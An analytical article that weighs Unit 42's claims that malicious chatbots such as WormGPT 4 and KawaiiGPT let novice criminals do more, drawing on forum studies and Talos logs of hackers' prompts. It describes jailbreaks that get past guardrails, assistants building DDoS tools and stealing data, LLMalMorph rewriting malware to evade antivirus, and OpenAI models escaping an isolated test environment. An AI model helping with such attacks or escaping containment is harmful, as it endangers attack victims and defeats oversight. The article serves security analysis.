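In a limited comparison of this kind, Lin and colleagues put the sellers' requests to GPT-3.5 using 96 public jailbreak prompts that still worked. In one case, GPT-3.5 produced the same code as a criminal service, apart from the comments. Most of the code was much less similar. For the five services they tested directly on code, the average overlap was between 0.20 and 0.26, where 1 means identical. They didn't test which set of code worked better.

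Existing scripts would make another good baseline. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe most cybercrime as relying on ready-made code and services that circulate underground. A new script helps such criminals only if it is better or easier to get than what they already have. Unit 42 didn't give the tools to novices either, so its claims about low-skill attackers rest on its researchers' judgment of the output.

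### Would security software stop the code?

The report includes no test against security products, although Palo Alto Networks makes such products. Andy Piazza, who works for the company, said that internal tests had found most LLM-generated malware easy to detect, according to CyberScoop. CyberScoop's article gives no figures and doesn't specify whether the tests covered WormGPT 4 or KawaiiGPT.

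Piazza explained the result to Information Security Media Group by calling generative AI "a complicated copy/paste capability" whose code resembles known samples. This goes too far, because models can write programs that match no existing one. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (October 2026) cites a study in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Copilot produced code that traditional security products struggled to detect, after the researchers bypassed the models' guardrails. It also describes LLMalMorph, a research system that uses a model to rewrite existing malware so that antivirus programs miss it. That takes more work than accepting a chatbot's first answer, so Piazza may still be right about simple scripts like the ones in the report.

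EscapeGPT's clean record on VirusTotal doesn't necessarily contradict him either. VirusTotal mainly examines files, while a company's security software also monitors what programs do. A new script could pass VirusTotal's check and still set off an alarm when it starts encrypting hundreds of documents.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) later examined 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way, and found only 12 of them on computers running Palo Alto Networks' endpoint protection. Most of the samples were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions. Unit 42 says the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. But the company can only count malware that it notices and can connect to AI, and code from a chatbot often carries no sign of its origin. The figures therefore can't show how often such code gets past the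 company's products.

Kyle Wilhoit, who leads threat research at Palo Alto Networks, was also more cautious than the report. According to Red Hot Cyber, he said the code could in theory work in a real attack but usually needs manual changes to keep standard security tools from blocking it immediately. The article misspells his name and doesn't say where he made the remark. His remark agrees with what Piazza told other reporters, but is less consistent with Unit 42's statement that KawaiiGPT's exfiltration script is a blueprint for a campaign "right out of the box". Someone who can't program would need help with those changes, and Unit 42 didn't test whether either chatbot could make them on request.

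## Do such tools let low-skill attackers do more?

Unit 42 makes two main claims. The first, "scale over skill", is that script kiddies with AI can run high-volume campaigns that are "qualitatively superior to past attacks". The second, "time compression", is that minutes of prompting can replace the work of researching a target, writing a personalised lure and coding basic tools. Unit 42 also warns that defenders can no longer rely on poor grammar or sloppy code to give an attacker away. It says an attacker needs only an internet connection and a basic understanding of how to write prompts.

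Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told CyberScoop that a user doesn't have to know the term "lateral movement" and can just ask, "How do I find other systems on the network?" That removes an obstacle for beginners, who often don't know what to search for. But any chatbot can turn a plain question into the right technical term, and network administrators have good reasons to ask this one. The published examples also don't show beginners using the tools. Unit 42's researchers seem to have asked KawaiiGPT for lateral movement by name. A sample that the tool's creator posted on Telegram also came from someone who knew some of the vocabulary, since the request was to scan an access point with Nmap, a well-known network scanner, and then exploit it.

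Before Unit 42's report, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* (January 2024) that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, partly by lowering the barrier for novice criminals. Those two years have passed, so there is now some evidence to check the prediction against. It helps to ask separately whether a novice can get malicious output, whether a novice can use it in a successful attack, and whether that requires a malicious LLM or an ordinary assistant would do.

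### Can a novice get the output?

Yes. Both tools are easy to reach, and both produced what Unit 42's researchers asked for.

How much time this saves is less clear. Unit 42 demonstrated only part of the work that it says now takes minutes, since none of the published samples involved researching a target and the phishing email was not personalised. It also compares the tools with an attacker who does everything by hand, but low-skill users of crime forums mostly copy ready-made scripts. A chatbot would therefore save them little time, and Hughes and colleagues found that they get little from AI coding tools compared with those scripts.

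The point about grammar is stronger, because a fraudster who writes poor English can now send large amounts of fluent English at almost no cost. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had been most disruptive in this kind of work, including scam messages and networks of fake social media accounts. "Scale over skill" therefore describes fraud better than hacking. But even in fraud, forum users reported a lot of manual editing and low returns, and some romance scammers complained that potential victims had become warier or were talking to chatbots instead.

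AI tools still produce sloppy code. Unit 42 calls the scripts from WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT rudimentary. *Keep going bro you've got this*, Cisco Talos' 2026 study of how criminals use AI, reports that even hackers who used much better assistants ended up with duplicated code and features that didn't work. On forums where people care about programming, members say they can recognise AI-written code by its style.

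### A ransomware attack from first access to payment

Suppose a novice with both tools wants to extort money from a small accounting firm. The table compares what Unit 42's samples provide with what the novice would still need.

| Step | What the samples provide | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | An email that poses as a bank and asks for card details | A way into the firm's network |
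| Spreading to other computers | A script that logs in to Linux computers | Valid login details |
| Stealing data | Code that sends files or saved emails out | A place to receive the data, and an idea of what is valuable |
| Avoiding detection | Nothing that Unit 42 tested | Changes that keep security software from stopping the attack |
| Encrypting files | A script for PDF files on Windows | A reliable way to restore them after payment |
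| Running the operation | Nothing | Servers and a safe way to talk to the victim |
| Getting paid | A ransom note with instructions for buying bitcoin | Negotiation, and a way to spend the money without getting caught |

The samples are most useful near the end of an attack. Unit 42's conclusion refers to a "full attack chain" that runs from a ransom note to exfiltration code, but an attacker needs neither until they are inside the network. The phishing email asks for card details, which would not get an attacker into an accounting firm's network. The scripts also don't work together, because the one for spreading runs on Linux and the one for encrypting runs on Windows.

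A novice could ask for better-matched pieces, and the tools might well supply them. An email that imitates the firm's IT department is an easy request, and it could get the novice a working password. Phishing is a common way in. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, exploitation of public-facing applications, or exploitation of remote services. Either tool would therefore probably help this attack most by improving the email.

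A novice could also buy the parts of an attack that the chatbot doesn't provide. Hughes and colleagues describe a criminal economy in which some groups specialise in breaking into systems and selling access, while others rent out infrastructure. This makes an attack more feasible for a beginner with money, but it weakens the argument that the chatbot lets beginners do more, because they can buy ready-made malware in the same economy.

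Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl make a broader version of this argument in *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank. They say that ransomware took off in the late 2010s because criminals changed how they did business, and that the attacks used many elements that had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. Gangs began to target organisations that could afford large ransoms, divided the work among specialists, took payment in cryptocurrency and built brands so that victims would trust them to keep their side of the deal, none of which a chatbot gives a novice.

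Lyne and MacColl go further and argue that access to victims doesn't limit today's ransomware business. When the Cl0p gang used a single flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data relating to over a thousand victims, it showed signs of struggling to handle so many. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform established gangs, but it applies less to novices, whose main problem is still gaining access.

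### What hackers' own logs show

The best evidence on whether novices succeed comes from records of hackers' own prompts. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these records on the computers where they run. Talos collected many of them, along with the hackers' instruction files and code. The hackers had accidentally exposed this material online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The records are more useful than adverts or screenshots because they show what happened after the first answer.

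Cisco Talos concluded that a hacker's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. In its clearest example of a novice, someone who understood little about programming wanted software for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many hijacked devices. The novice knew what the software should do, and the AI assistant built a basic version. But the devices failed to connect properly, and the novice could do little except complain and give short orders. By then the assistant had started to refuse, and the novice had to argue with it over every fix. The novice seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, which Talos thought might be enough to sell attacks if the assistant kept cooperating.

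This case supports Unit 42 more than Talos's general conclusion suggests. Someone who could barely program obtained working attack software. Afterwards, they were held back partly by refusals, which a malicious LLM is meant to remove, and partly by being unable to tell what had gone wrong. An unrestricted model would have helped with the second problem only if it was good at finding faults in its own code.

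AI made a bigger difference to people who already had some relevant skill but were weak programmers. One experienced bulk-mail operator had an AI assistant build and run a system for testing tens of millions of old email addresses. Talos judged that AI had significantly expanded this person's reach. Yet the digital signatures that email providers use to verify a sender were broken throughout the period covered by the logs, and much of the assistant's work was fixing problems it had caused. A French-speaking hacker with similarly modest programming skills turned public research on a flaw in web software into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. The hacker collected data from only 54 of the 9,180 computers on the target list, about 0.6%, but automation can make even a low success rate worthwhile.

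In other cases the assistant did a lot of work without success. A Brazilian tester, who may have had permission for some of the work, had one try around 1.9 million passwords against a website without a successful login. But a Chinese-speaking user who gave little direction, mostly goals and occasional hints, still got recordings from live surveillance-camera platforms after an assistant carried out thousands of steps. An attempt to take over a server failed.

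Talos found skilled attackers using Hephaestus, a set of AI agents that could run an intrusion from reconnaissance to lasting access without human action. They compromised several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. If skilled users gain this much and novices gain a DDoS tool they can't repair, AI is widening the gap between them, even though both can do more.

The logs are limited evidence. They come from people careless enough to expose them, and Talos gives no overall success rate. Most are from mainstream assistants, so they can't show how well WormGPT 4's customers are doing.

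### What the forums show

Hughes and colleagues studied a different group, users of open crime forums. They collected 97,895 discussion threads about AI, from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later extended the collection to July 2026. They found no significant evidence that novices had succeeded in using jailbroken or custom criminal models to learn or to build working tools. Most posts about these products were requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, or complaints that the code didn't work without expert help. Interest had also been falling since early 2024.

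Part of Hughes and colleagues' explanation is social. Newcomers come to these forums for company and status as well as knowledge, and a chatbot offers little company or status. The researchers compare playing with criminal AI to other things beginners do to feel like hackers, such as installing a version of Linux that professional security testers use.

People with a profitable method may keep quiet about it, and the study doesn't cover private groups. Hughes and colleagues reply that real gains would have produced guides, services and tools for sale, as earlier innovations did. This is a reasonable argument against large-scale gains, but it can't rule out a few hundred successful beginners on Telegram, where WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT have their channels.

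### Is a malicious LLM necessary?

Such tools usually don't let low-skill attackers do more. Most of the hackers in Talos's logs got what they wanted from mainstream models, and Talos concluded that guardrails had given little protection. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models also have to serve people who look for vulnerabilities or test networks for a living. Those people do much of the same work as attackers.

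Hughes and colleagues reached a more favourable view of guardrails. Forum users complained from late 2024 that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within days or weeks, and in 2026 the methods they shared became more elaborate. The two findings can be reconciled, because Talos mostly studied people who were already getting work done with an assistant, whereas the forums also included people who had given up. The requests probably differed too, and a model is more likely to help with a network scan than with something openly criminal.

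Talos did find one case where an unrestricted model clearly helped an attacker. A Spanish-speaking hacker spent a long time trying to get a mainstream model to look for weaknesses in small apps that run inside Telegram. After the hacker switched to an uncensored model, the work went quickly, and in at least one case the AI agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. This is good evidence that refusals slow attackers down, but it's a weak argument for buying WormGPT 4, because anyone can download an uncensored model for free.

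The most advanced campaign known when Unit 42 published its report also used a mainstream model. Earlier in November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model, Claude, to automate large parts of successful attacks, and CyberScoop noted that WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT fell short of this. The hackers were conducting espionage and were not novices. Hughes and colleagues point out that, even in Anthropic's account, the AI coordinated ordinary open-source tools on a larger scale and did not invent new techniques. They also cite a rebuttal suggesting a high failure rate. The campaign therefore provides little evidence about beginners, but it suggests that capable attackers don't need a model marketed for crime.

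The most likely customers for a malicious LLM are people who can't get past a mainstream model's refusals and don't know how to run an uncensored model. Many novices fit this description, but they are also the people least able to use the output.

### Are criminals using these two tools?

The evidence in Unit 42's report is too weak to support its statement that its analysis "confirms that attackers are actively using malicious LLMs". That evidence consists of adverts, the membership of two Telegram channels and user numbers that KawaiiGPT's author reported. Unit 42 doesn't name a victim or trace any attack, or any malware found in one, to either tool.

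Some criminals probably use these tools, though joining a free channel is weak evidence of that. Logs like Talos's could confirm criminal use, and Talos's logs do confirm it for mainstream assistants and at least one uncensored model.

Broad statistics don't show whether such tools let low-skill attackers do more. The headline figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, from October 2026, doesn't separate beginners from established gangs. A link to AI could also mean anything from a translated email to an attack that software ran by itself.

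### What have stronger models changed since November 2025?

AI's abilities have changed more than the results observed for novices. Talos describes an incident during an authorised test with relaxed safeguards, in which OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment, found and combined real vulnerabilities, and broke into working systems, all without human guidance. Britain's NCSC described the progress in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026).

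This matters for the accounting firm because a model that can break into a network on its own provides the step missing from Unit 42's samples. It could also do the troubleshooting that the DDoS novice couldn't. To the extent that WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT are wrappers around models that keep improving, they would improve too, so Unit 42's samples from 2025 may already understate what the two products can do.

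So far there is little sign in attacks that such tools let low-skill attackers do more. In the forum data from 2026, many criminals have adopted Claude, mostly for ordinary programming, but newcomers still complain that they can't get anything useful without expertise. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and deception. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Defenders are also using AI to find flaws, and the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

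The NCSC nevertheless expects a sharp increase. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger was that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, not that AI had created new kinds of attack. The agency also thinks it highly likely that criminals or states will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. These forecasts cover attackers in general. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts greater speed, scale and efficiency, which would help experienced criminals at least as much as beginners.

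Novices will probably gain more from AI agents that carry out an attack than they did from chatbots that provide a script, because an agent can test its own work and try again. How soon that happens depends on whether novices can get agents to follow malicious instructions, and on the non-technical parts of the job. Lyne and MacColl note that a person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and supervised every stage of JADEPUFFER, a 2026 ransomware operation that press and industry reports presented as the work of an AI agent.
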